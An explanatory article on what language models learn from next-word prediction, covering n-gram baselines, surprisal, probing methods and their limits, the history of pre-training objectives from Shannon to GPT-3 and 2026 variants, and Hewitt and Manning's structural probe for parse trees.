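# What language models learn from predicting the next word, beyond word and n-gram frequencies

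## Background on word prediction, n-grams, probes and surprisal

A language model assigns probabilities to words given other words. The most familiar kind takes the beginning of a text and gives every possible next word a probability. Developers train these models on very large amounts of ordinary writing, and the trained models can also translate, answer questions and write code. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what such a model has learned. Predicting words well might require information about grammar and about the things a text describes, or it might require much less, since a system that only counts how often words occur and follow one another already predicts fairly well.

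Most of the experiments on this question use English text and models with at most about 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest models have many trillions, according to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

### Predicting the next token

In one of Jurafsky and Martin's illustrations, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word and 0.33 to "the", and spreads the rest over the other words in its vocabulary. Models actually work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are single tokens, but the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy is split into 27.

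Next-token prediction, the usual training task, goes through a text position by position. At each position the model receives the tokens that really came before and computes its probabilities. It then incurs a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. The training loss is the average of these penalties over a stretch of T tokens:

loss = (1/T) × Σ −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

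Here wₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all T positions. The penalty is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty. Jurafsky and Martin point out that nobody has to label the text, since it already contains the right answers.

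Each of these penalties is a word's surprisal, its negative log-probability in its context. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. The training loss is the model's average surprisal per token. Psychologists adopted surprisal because people tend to read higher-surprisal words more slowly.

A model can lower its loss by using any regularity that helps it assign a higher probability to the actual next token, whether that regularity is a rule of grammar or a habit of phrasing. A low loss therefore doesn't show what the model has learned or how it arrives at its probabilities, so researchers need to compare the model with a system whose information they know exactly.

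### What counting can and cannot do

An n-gram model is such a system. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words: a unigram is one word, a bigram two, a trigram three. A trigram model estimates the probability of a word w from the two words before it, u and v, by dividing one count by another:

p(w | u v) = count(u v w) / count(u v)

A bigram model does the same with one preceding word. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant information system in Berkeley. In these sentences, "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is 0.33. Such counts also capture some grammar. The word after "to" is usually a verb, and the word after "eat" is usually a noun or an adjective. A bigram model's probabilities reflect both facts, even though the model has no categories for verbs or nouns.

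An n-gram model based on raw counts gives a perfectly good sentence a probability of zero if it contains a sequence missing from the corpus. Jurafsky and Martin tabulate the bigrams for eight words from the restaurant sentences, and most of the possible pairs have a count of zero even though the words were chosen because they go well together. One remedy is backoff, in which the model drops the earliest word of the context and looks up the shorter sequence, repeating this until it finds one that the corpus contains. In the simplest version, "stupid backoff", each step multiplies the result by a fixed weight, typically 0.4. The results no longer add up to 1, so they are scores and only loosely probabilities, but they are good enough for research. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) uses stupid backoff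 to compare neural models with n-grams of up to five words.

Consider the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", which Jurafsky and Martin use to illustrate agreement between subject and verb. Suppose that a corpus of 100 million words gave the following counts, all of them invented:

| Model | Context it looks up | Occurrences of the context | Followed by "is" | Followed by "are" |
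|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | none | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Trigram | "the cabinet" | 1,000 | 60 | 3 |
| 4-gram | "to the cabinet" | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 5-gram | "keys to the cabinet" | 4 | 0 | 0 |

After "The keys to the cabinet", the trigram model gives "is" a probability of 60/1,000 = 0.06 and "are" 3/1,000 = 0.003. The correct verb is "are", because the subject is "keys", but the trigram model conditions only on the last two words, "the cabinet". The 5-gram model does condition on "keys", but the corpus has neither verb after "keys to the cabinet". It therefore backs off twice, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.0096 for "is" and 0.00048 for "are", so the score for "is" is still twenty times as high.

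Word frequency also favours "is" in this corpus, by two to one, and local sequences favour it even more strongly. To get "are" right in general, a predictor needs information about structure, because "keys" heads the subject and "cabinet" belongs to a phrase inside that subject, however long the phrase becomes. Sometimes it also needs information about meaning. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, "it" refers to the chicken. If "wide" replaces "tired", "it" refers to the road, although the grammar is the same.

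These kinds of information are hard to separate in practice. If the invented corpus had contained "keys to the cabinet are" three times, the 5-gram model would have produced the right verb by lookup. A model can also often predict well by choosing a word related in topic to its neighbours, without analysing who did what to whom. Michaelov and colleagues therefore treat a word's similarity to its context as a simple predictor, alongside frequency and n-gram probability. One correct prediction is weak evidence that a model uses structure, so experimenters need many sentences in which the simple cues point to the wrong answer or to none.

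They often build such sentences as minimal pairs. A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, where the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. Because the two sentences have the same length and differ in only one word, a difference in probability has few possible causes. But a model can still pass without using the subject. With the counts above, a trigram model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "the cabinet", whatever the subject, so it fails on "The keys to the cabinet are" and passes on "The key to the cabinet is". BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs, covers many grammatical phenomena in this format. The format tests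 only a model's output, so a pass doesn't show what inside the model produced it.

### Hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers (12 to 96 or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin). Each layer computes a new vector for each token by combining the token's vector from the layer below with a weighted sum of information from other tokens' vectors. The network computes these weights anew for each text, a step called attention. The vectors that the layers produce are the model's hidden states.

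The vector for "cabinet" starts out much the same in every sentence. A few layers up, it can hold information from "keys". The network computes its probabilities for the next token from the last layer's vector at "cabinet", so "keys" can make "are" more probable only if information from it has reached that vector.

In a model trained on next-token prediction, a hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. In masked prediction, the task used to train BERT, training hides some of the tokens in a text and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. If the verb is hidden in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a masked model can use "on the table" as well as "keys" to predict it. Its hidden state for "keys" may also contain information about later words. This gives masked models an advantage in some tests of what hidden states contain, but makes them awkward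 for studies of reading, where researchers want the probability of a word given only the words a reader has already read.

### Probes, and what they can establish

A hidden state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which people can rarely interpret by eye. Researchers therefore train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property from hidden states. To test for the subject's grammatical number, a researcher could run a trained language model on several thousand sentences, record the hidden state at the word before the verb, and label each state singular or plural. The researcher would then train a classifier on some of the labeled states and test it on the rest, without changing the language model. If the classifier does well on the new sentences, the hidden states encode the subject's number, in the sense that it can be recovered from them. The structural probe applies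 the same idea to whole parse trees.

A probe's score means little without a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a score of 87.8, which could be high or low depending on the baseline. One baseline is a probe that always predicts the most common label. A more demanding one is a probe trained on the same network with random weights. Several of the studies that Belinkov reviews found that a probe could recover a significant amount of information even from random features.

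A probe's accuracy may also reflect what the probe itself has learned rather than what the language model has. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task with arbitrary labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. In a hypothetical example, a probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, while one that scores 90% and 65% has a selectivity of 25 and is better evidence about the language model, despite its lower accuracy. Linear probes, which only multiply the numbers in a vector by weights and add them up, tend to be more selective than non-linear ones. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that a non-linear classifier may memorise its training examples, leading the researcher to credit the language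 model with syntax that its hidden states never held. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, in work that Belinkov discusses, argue instead for using the most complex probe available, because a weak probe can miss some of the information and a complex one gives the best estimate of how much is there.

Even if a probe passes every check, it shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy showed this with training data in which the probed property had the same value in every example. The property could not help with the model's task, yet a probe could learn to predict it from the hidden states. However, Charles Lovering and colleagues found that the more easily a probe could extract a property, the more the model's predictions tended to agree with it. This correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't establish whether a model uses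 a particular property. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge care about what to conclude from the mere presence of information.

Researchers need an intervention to show that a model uses the information. They might change the hidden state at "cabinet" so that the probe's output flips from plural to singular, let the network finish its computation, and check whether "is" becomes more likely relative to "are". They could also remove the information altogether. If the output changes as predicted, and a comparable but irrelevant change has no such effect, that is good evidence that the model uses the subject's number when it predicts the verb.

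Language models' surprisal values correlate with human measures such as reading times. A third claim, that the grammar the models encode and use explains this correlation, needs its own evidence, because a system that only counts word sequences can produce part of the match. Oh and Linzen note in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that n-gram probabilities already have substantial value for predicting how long people spend on each word.

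A model that is better at grammar can match human readers less well. People often accept "The keys on the table is rusty", apparently because they take the nearer noun for the subject, and Oh and Linzen report that transformers make this kind of agreement error much less often. To argue that encoded grammar explains a match with people, a study has to show either that the grammar improves the fit to the human measure after accounting for frequency and n-grams, or that the fit gets worse when an intervention removes the grammar.

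## How next-word prediction became the general pre-training task

For decades, a language model was a component of a speech recogniser or a translation system. If a recording could be heard as either "recognise speech" or "wreck a nice beach", the recogniser chose the wording with the higher probability under the language model. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers made the same training task, predicting the next word, the first stage of building almost any system that works with text. For a time, some other training tasks seemed to work better.

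### Prediction before pre-training

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used prediction to measure how much information a letter of English carries on average. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26 = 4.70 bits. Accounting for how often each letter occurs lowers the figure to 4.14 bits. Knowing the preceding letter lowers it to 3.56 bits, and knowing the preceding two lowers it to about 3.3.

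The available frequency tables went no further, so Shannon had a person predict the text. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, learning the right letter after each guess, and got 89 of 129 right. In a longer experiment, the subject's first guess was right 60% of the time with 14 preceding letters known and 80% with 100 known. Shannon estimated that contexts of up to 100 letters reduce the uncertainty to roughly one bit per letter. The exact figure is doubtful because, as Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) point out in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, the experiment used only one subject.

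Shannon attributed the subject's success to every speaker's implicit knowledge of words, idioms, clichés and grammar. The experiment measures how much this knowledge helps prediction overall, but does not separate the contribution of grammar from that of stock phrases. A language model's training loss has the same limitation.

N-gram models can't use long contexts, because most long sequences never occur in the training text. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) proposed getting around this by learning a vector for each word. A trigram model that has seen "the cat slept" learns nothing from it about what follows "the dog". In a neural model, training gives "cat" and "dog" similar vectors if they occur in similar contexts, so a sentence about one also changes the predictions for the other. The network looked up the vectors of the preceding few words,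 joined them and computed a probability for every word in the vocabulary. *The Objective Wars*, an essay on the history of training objectives, reports that the network's perplexity was 10 to 20% lower than that of the best n-gram model. (Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so a perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.) Training took three weeks on 40 processors, too long for the improvement to be worthwhile in a speech recogniser.

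The word vectors proved more useful than the predictions. In 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston trained a network on language modelling alongside labelled tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, to improve its labelling of who did what to whom. Word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, removed most of Bengio's network and kept the vectors. One version predicts a word from the four words on each side, and another predicts the surrounding words from the middle one. According to *The Objective Wars*, Word2vec could process a large news corpus on a single machine in about a day. People downloaded the vectors and discarded the model that had produced them. But each word has only one vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a financial institution.

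### Pre-training a whole network

Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, transferred the whole network instead of the word vectors alone. They used LSTMs, neural networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. An LSTM trained from scratch to classify film reviews as positive or negative misclassified 13.50% of the test reviews. Starting from word2vec vectors reduced the error to 10.00%. Training the LSTM first to predict the next word in the reviews reduced the error to 7.64% according to the paper's results table, or 8.98% according to its text.

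Dai and Le got a lower error in this experiment, 7.24%, when they pre-trained an LSTM as an autoencoder, which reads a whole review into a vector and then reproduces the review from it. They suggested that a language model may learn only what it needs for the next few words. On a smaller set of single-sentence reviews, pre-training on next-word prediction raised the error slightly, from 20.3% to 21.7%. On newsgroup posts, it did a little better than the autoencoder. These results were good evidence for pre-training on unlabelled text, but they didn't settle which task to use.

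The method soon spread beyond classification. Translation systems of the time had an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Ramachandran, Liu and Le observed in *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) that a decoder without its encoder is essentially a language model. They therefore trained one language model on source-language text and another on target-language text, then used the first model's parameters to initialise the encoder and the second's to initialise the decoder.

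ELMo and ULMFiT, both from 2018, adapted language models to other tasks in different ways. ELMo trained one LSTM to predict the next word and another to predict the previous word, then fed their combined hidden states into a separate network built for each task. Because these states depended on the surrounding words, "bank" could have a different vector in every sentence. ULMFiT fine-tuned the language model itself to classify texts.

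### GPT-1

In June 2018 OpenAI introduced the first GPT model in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues wanted one network that would need hardly any changes from task to task. They used a 12-layer transformer, which can draw on distant words more directly than an LSTM can. They first trained it to predict the next token in over 7,000 unpublished books, which they chose because books contain long stretches of continuous text. ELMo had used a corpus of similar size, but its sentences were shuffled.

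The second stage was fine-tuning on labelled examples. Radford and colleagues rewrote each task as a single sequence of tokens. To decide whether one sentence follows from another, for example, the model reads the first sentence, a separator and then the second sentence. One added layer turns the hidden state at the end of the sequence into probabilities for the possible labels. The model also continued to predict tokens during this stage, so that it minimised

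fine-tuning loss = −log p(correct label | text) + 0.5 × next-token loss

Fine-tuning usually needed only three passes through the labelled data. The fine-tuned models set new records on 9 of 12 datasets, in several cases beating systems designed for that one task. The best reported accuracy rose from 77.6% to 86.5% on a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, and from 53.3% to 59.0% on exam questions about a passage.

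To find out how much of this came from pre-training, Radford and colleagues trained the same transformer on the labelled data alone. The scores below are accuracies or similar measures, with a maximum of 100.

| Task | With pre-training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence acceptable English? (CoLA) | 45.4 | 18.9 |
| How similar are two sentences in meaning? (STS-B) | 82.0 | 30.9 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 88.1 | 71.2 |
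| Is the film review positive? (SST-2) | 91.3 | 84.0 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 81.8 | 75.7 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 70.3 | 65.5 |
| Are two news sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 82.3 | 79.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE, small dataset) | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Average | 74.7 | 59.9 |

Pre-training helped on every task, but CoLA and STS-B account for about two-thirds of the average difference of 14.8 points. A shortage of labels does not seem to be the main reason pre-training helped. CoLA and STS-B each have fewer than 10,000 training examples, but MRPC and RTE have even fewer, and their gains are among the smallest in the table. MNLI gained six points despite having almost 400,000 examples. An LSTM pre-trained in the same way averaged 69.1, so the transformer also contributed to the result.

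The ablation compares next-token prediction with no pre-training, so it can't show that this task is better than another pre-training task. Radford and colleagues noted that nobody yet knew which objective worked best.

### BERT and the words to the right

Google's BERT appeared four months later and did better on almost all the same tasks. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued that reading only from left to right was a serious handicap. A transformer that sees the text on both sides can't be trained on ordinary next-token prediction, because the token it has to predict is already in its input. They therefore trained the model to predict a random 15% of the tokens. They replaced 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. Because any visible token might be one it had to predict, the model had to keep useful information about all of them.

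BERT also trained on more text than GPT-1 (about 3.3 billion words against 800 million) and had a second training task, judging whether one passage followed another. For a fair comparison, Devlin and colleagues trained a masked model and a left-to-right model of the same size on the same data, both without the second task. The masked model scored 0.5 points higher on film reviews and 1.8 higher on MNLI. The gap was larger on MRPC (86.5 against 77.5) and on SQuAD, where the model marks the answer to a question in a passage (87.9 against 77.8).

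Much of the left-to-right model's large deficit on SQuAD came from not having access to later words when it answered, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that masked prediction led to more learning. To mark where an answer begins, a model uses the hidden state of each word in the passage, and in a left-to-right model that state contains nothing about the words that follow. Devlin and colleagues added an untrained LSTM that read the hidden states in both directions and learned only during fine-tuning. This raised the left-to-right model's score to 84.9, which closed about 70% of the gap. The same addition slightly lowered the MRPC score, so the missing context doesn't explain every difference.

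### Comparing prediction with other tasks

A month before BERT, *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared four tasks for pre-training closely matched LSTMs on the same kind of text: language modelling, English–German translation, predicting the neighbouring sentence (skip-thought) and autoencoding. Zhang and Bowman then froze the networks and trained probes to recover grammatical information from their hidden states. One probe predicted each word's supertag, a detailed label for how the word combines with its neighbours. In "she was running the office", the supertag of "running" records that it takes an object. There are 1,327 supertags, and the supertags of a sentence's words nearly determine its parse.

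The table gives the accuracy of the supertag probes, in per cent, for the best layer of networks trained on 5 million sentences. The last column gives the accuracy when the probes were trained on only 1% of the labelled sentences.

| Pre-training | All probe data | 1% of probe data |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, both directions | 92.6 | 83.0 |
| Translation | 92.2 | 81.2 |
| Predicting the neighbouring sentence | 88.6 | 75.1 |
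| None (random parameters) | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Language modelling, left to right only | 84.0 | 74.3 |
| Autoencoding | 83.7 | 68.7 |

Language modelling scored highest, though only in the form that ELMo used, with one model for each direction. Its lead over translation was small, but it needed less data. After 1 million sentences it scored 92.5, slightly more than translation did after 5 million. Zhang and Bowman caution that the test may suit language models, because they incur a loss at every word and the probes also predict one label per word.

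When the probes were trained on all their data, the left-to-right model scored below a network with random parameters. The left-to-right model processes "running" before "the office", so its representation of "running" can't include the object that follows, while the random network reads in both directions. With plenty of labelled examples, a probe can memorise which label goes with each combination of neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman checked this by training probes to name the neighbouring words, and the random network did better on this task than any trained network. With only 1% of the probe data, memorising no longer worked, and the left-to-right model scored 12 points above the random network.

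In December 2018, Wang, Hula and colleagues published a broader comparison, *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* They pre-trained LSTMs on 19 tasks and combinations of tasks, froze them, and measured how well they served as a basis for GLUE, a benchmark containing the eight tasks in the GPT-1 table and a small ninth one on pronouns. Language modelling was the best single task, with an average score of 70.4, compared with 68.2 for an LSTM with random parameters. Translation scored 68.1 with German and 68.4 with Russian, and predicting replies on Reddit scored 66.9.

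These differences are small, given that the random network's score had a standard deviation of 0.4 across Wang and colleagues' repeated runs. About 70% of language modelling's lead over the random network comes from CoLA, which tests whether sentences are acceptable English. Language modelling scored 30.7 on it, compared with 16.9 for the random network and at most 21.3 for any other single task. But on similarity of meaning, language modelling did slightly worse than no pre-training.

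The amount of text does not explain the result, because a language model trained on 4 million sentences still averaged 70.1, while the translation models had more than 3 million sentence pairs. The design probably makes the differences look smaller than they are, because every network, including the random one, received word vectors from an already trained part of ELMo, and the final classifier could use these vectors directly.

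The two studies support language modelling more clearly as a source of information about grammar than about meaning. They offer less support for left-to-right prediction in particular, because Wang and colleagues also combined a forward and a backward model.

### Why next-token prediction prevailed

At the end of 2018, masked prediction looked like the better choice. But the tests that favoured it were mostly classification tasks, each of which required collecting labels and fine-tuning a separate copy of the model. OpenAI skipped this step with its next two models.

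The paper on GPT-2, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), starts from the fact that a system built for one task estimates p(output | input). A general system may have to translate a sentence or summarise it, so it needs to estimate

p(output | input, task)

In ordinary text, the task, the input and the output can all appear as words. For example, a travel article might contain the sentence "The French for 'cheese' is 'fromage'". A model that predicts "fromage" from the words before it is translating, and the phrase "the French for" specifies the task. The training loss on such tokens is the same loss a developer would use to train a translator. A model with the lowest possible loss on all text would therefore do as well as possible on every task the text contains. Whether training gets close to that loss has to be tested by experiment.

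The GPT-1 paper already contained some evidence of this. Radford and colleagues tested the model before fine-tuning by turning tasks into predictions. To classify a film review, they added the word "very" at the end and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was the more probable next word. Scores on this and three other tasks rose steadily as pre-training went on.

GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, could also pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A user might write three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, and the model would continue with the French translation. The examples make some continuations more probable than others, as any earlier text does, without changing the model's parameters.

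*The Objective Wars* attributes the success of next-token prediction mainly to this move from classification to generation. A left-to-right model produces text by predicting a token, adding it to the context and predicting again. BERT has no equally direct way to write a paragraph. OpenAI also found in 2020 that the loss falls as a power law in model size and the amount of data, so each doubling reduces it by a roughly constant proportion. Developers could therefore expect to improve the same model by making it larger, without inventing a new task.

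Efficiency may also have favored next-token prediction, which gives the model something to learn at every position, whereas BERT's loss covers only 15% of them. Devlin and colleagues found that the masked model learned slightly more slowly per training step at first, but it overtook the left-to-right model in accuracy almost immediately. ELECTRA, a 2020 model, removed the 15% limit by replacing some tokens with plausible alternatives and judging whether each token was the original. According to *The Objective Wars*, it matched RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, with about a quarter of the computation. It still didn't displace GPT-style models, which suggests that being able to generate text mattered more than efficiency. Masked prediction remains common in models that represent texts as vectors, for instance for search.

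Next-token prediction became the general pre-training task because a single model trained this way could do many tasks on request, and do them better as it grew. It was not chosen because an experiment had shown that it teaches a model the most about language.

### From prediction to understanding

Many researchers think that learning to predict the next word leads to something like understanding. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the GPT-1 paper, has illustrated this with a detective novel. If the last page reads "the murderer is" followed by a name, a reader who predicts the name well must have followed the plot.

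The argument can be made more exact. Let p stand for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's. Over a large amount of text, the model's average loss is

average loss = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy, the uncertainty that would remain even with the true probabilities, which Shannon estimated for letters. D(p ‖ q) is the average of log p − log q over the tokens that occur. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities match the true ones. The true probabilities depend on whatever produced the text, including the grammar of the language, the facts the text describes and the writer's intentions. A model could bring D down to zero only if its predictions reflected all of these wherever they affect the next word.

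No actual model reaches the minimum loss, and above that minimum, rare cases that show what a model has learned have very little effect on its average loss. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is a verb for which the nearby words suggest the wrong form, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". A model that learns agreement might raise the probability of the right verb from 0.1 to 0.8. Its surprisal at those verbs would fall by log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and its average loss by 0.003 bits per token. Another model could learn nothing about agreement and still lower its average loss by about the same amount, if it got slightly better at common phrases so that the probability of every actual next token rose by 0.2%.

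In defense of the argument, a model that has learned the common phrases can plausibly improve only by learning harder regularities, so with enough training it will have to learn them too. N-gram models do stop improving where neural models continue. But this defense depends on how much a model can improve by using frequency, phrasing and topic before learning structure becomes easier, and nobody can work that out from the loss alone. The loss also doesn't show whether a model followed the plot of the detective novel or had seen a summary of it.

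High scores on benchmarks such as GLUE don't show that a model has learned more than word statistics either, since models pre-trained on sentences with shuffled words still do well on many GLUE tasks. The argument gives a reason to expect that a good predictor has learned more, but researchers still have to test each model.

### Training objectives in 2026

Next-token prediction is still the standard way to pre-train models that generate text. Most of the recent changes add to it. In multi-token prediction, which Meta researchers proposed in 2024, the model has several output layers on top of a shared network. From the hidden state at position t, each of them predicts a different later token:

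loss at position t = −log p₁(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ) − … − log pₙ(wₜ₊ₙ | w₁, …, wₜ)

Multi-token prediction with n = 1 is the ordinary next-token loss. A larger n requires the hidden state to carry information about the text beyond the next token, which is roughly what Dai and Le thought a language model might lack. *The Objective Wars* describes the benefit for training as contested. The gain in generation speed is clearer, because the extra outputs can draft several tokens that the model then checks in one step. Meta reported generation about three times as fast. DeepSeek-V3 adopted the method in December 2024, and other open models, including Qwen3-Next and Nemotron, also document it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their pre-training recipes.

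Diffusion language models depart further from left-to-right prediction. They learn to fill in texts with any proportion of tokens masked, up to all of them. To generate text, the model starts with only masks and fills in some positions at each step, using the visible tokens on both sides. Since it fills several positions at once, it needs far fewer steps than there are tokens. According to *The Objective Wars*, Google's Gemini Diffusion produces about 1,500 tokens per second, roughly ten times as many as Gemini Flash, with comparable scores on quality benchmarks. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from Renmin University and Ant Group, is another example.

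Developers normally use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, only after pre-training. Two proposals from 2025 apply it to the prediction of ordinary text. In Microsoft's Reinforcement Pre-Training, a model writes out some reasoning before it predicts a token and receives a reward if the prediction is right. Nvidia's RLP instead bases the reward on how much the reasoning lowers the surprisal of the token that really comes next:

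reward = log p(next token | context, reasoning) − log p(next token | context)

Both methods take the right answer from the text, so they need no human labels. They use much more computation per token than ordinary pre-training, because the model generates a passage of reasoning for each prediction it practises.

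## Recovering parse trees from a model's hidden states

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether hidden states encode the grammatical structure of a whole sentence, not just one fact about it, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 papers on syntax in transformers, credits this structural probe with making probing popular. Researchers have since raised several objections to this probe and to probing in general.

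### Distance in a dependency tree

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, its head. One word, usually the main verb, has no head and is the root. In "Keys to the cabinet vanished", the root is "vanished". "Keys" depends on it as its subject, "to" depends on "keys", "cabinet" on "to", and "the" on "cabinet". (Some annotation schemes link "cabinet" directly to "keys".)

The distance between two words in a parse tree is the number of links on the path between them. "Cabinet" is next to "vanished" in the sentence but three links away in the tree, while "keys" is one link away. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", in which "was" is one link from "chef" and four from "store". A model that relied on adjacent words might continue as if the store had run out of food.

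Two words are linked in a parse tree when their tree distance is 1. So if hidden states encode the distance between every pair of words, they also encode the tree, except for which word in each linked pair is the head.

### How the probe works

The probe takes the hidden states of two words, hᵢ and hⱼ, from one layer of a trained model and predicts their distance:

predicted distance = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

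B is a matrix of weights that converts a hidden state into another vector, often a much shorter one. The double bars stand for a vector's length, so the prediction is the sum of the squares of the numbers in B(hᵢ − hⱼ). Hidden states hold a lot besides grammar, and B can pick out the part that matters for the tree. The same B has to work for every sentence. Training chooses it to minimise the average error over all pairs of words:

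loss for a sentence of n words = (1/n²) × Σ |tree distance − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked considerably better than ordinary ones but left the reason open. The explanation may be geometric. If every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the other links, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two words k links apart is exactly k. Ordinary distances can't match a tree in which three words share a head, because each word would have to be 1 away from the head and 2 away from the other two. Every pair would then have to lie on opposite sides of the head, which is impossible with three words.

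Suppose that a trained probe made these predictions, which are invented, for the example sentence:

| Pair | Tree distance | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| the – cabinet | 1 | 0.8 |
| to – cabinet | 1 | 1.1 |
| keys – to | 1 | 1.2 |
| cabinet – vanished | 3 | 1.5 |
| keys – vanished | 1 | 1.7 |
| keys – cabinet | 2 | 1.9 |
| to – the | 2 | 2.2 |
| to – vanished | 2 | 2.3 |
| the – vanished | 4 | 2.6 |
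| keys – the | 3 | 2.9 |

To turn the predictions into a tree, a program goes down the list and links each pair of words unless a path already connects them. The result is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Here the first four pairs connect all five words, so the program stops. Three of the four links are right, for a score of 75%, but the program has attached "vanished" to "cabinet" instead of "keys". This measure, the undirected unlabelled attachment score, ignores which word is the head and what kind of relation joins the two. Linking each word to the next would score 50% on this sentence.

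Hewitt and Manning also report the rank correlation between predicted and true distances across all pairs of words. A second probe predicts a word's depth, its distance from the root, as ‖Bhᵢ‖². A head is always closer to the root than the words that depend on it, so depth gives the direction of each edge, which the distances leave out.

### Scores for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on separate parts of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English news sentences parsed by hand.

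| Source of the tree | Links recovered (%) | Correlation with tree distances |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same vectors, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| The same vectors, passed through an untrained LSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
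| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

The most informative comparison is with the untrained LSTM, which mixes in information from the surrounding words but has learned nothing about how they combine. The trees recovered from it were mostly chains of neighbouring words with simple deviations. The probe recovered 23 percentage points more of the links from BERT-large. The depth probe found the root in 90.1% of sentences with BERT-large, against 64.4% with the untrained LSTM.

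The scores peaked at the first of ELMo's two LSTM layers and a little past the middle of both BERT models. Giving B more than 64 to 128 rows did not improve the scores further. The hidden states have 768 or 1,024 dimensions, so the tree takes up a fairly small part of the space.

### What later studies found in other models

These 2019 findings covered two models that could both use the words on either side of a given word. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) applied the same probe to GPT-2, which reads only from left to right. The largest version of GPT-2 matched BERT-base's correlation of 0.85. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) probed 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. In most of them, the probe worked best on a layer in the first half of the network, somewhat earlier than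 in BERT. Models with higher probe scores did not reliably do better on grammar tests.

An average score can also hide failures on the sentences that matter most. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained probes on BERT-large and two left-to-right models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes recovered links far more accurately than raw hidden states did, but they tended to link nearby words. Putting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered the share of subject–verb links the probes found by about 40 percentage points at a distance of three words. For the most deeply embedded words, the probes were about as accurate as the raw hidden states.

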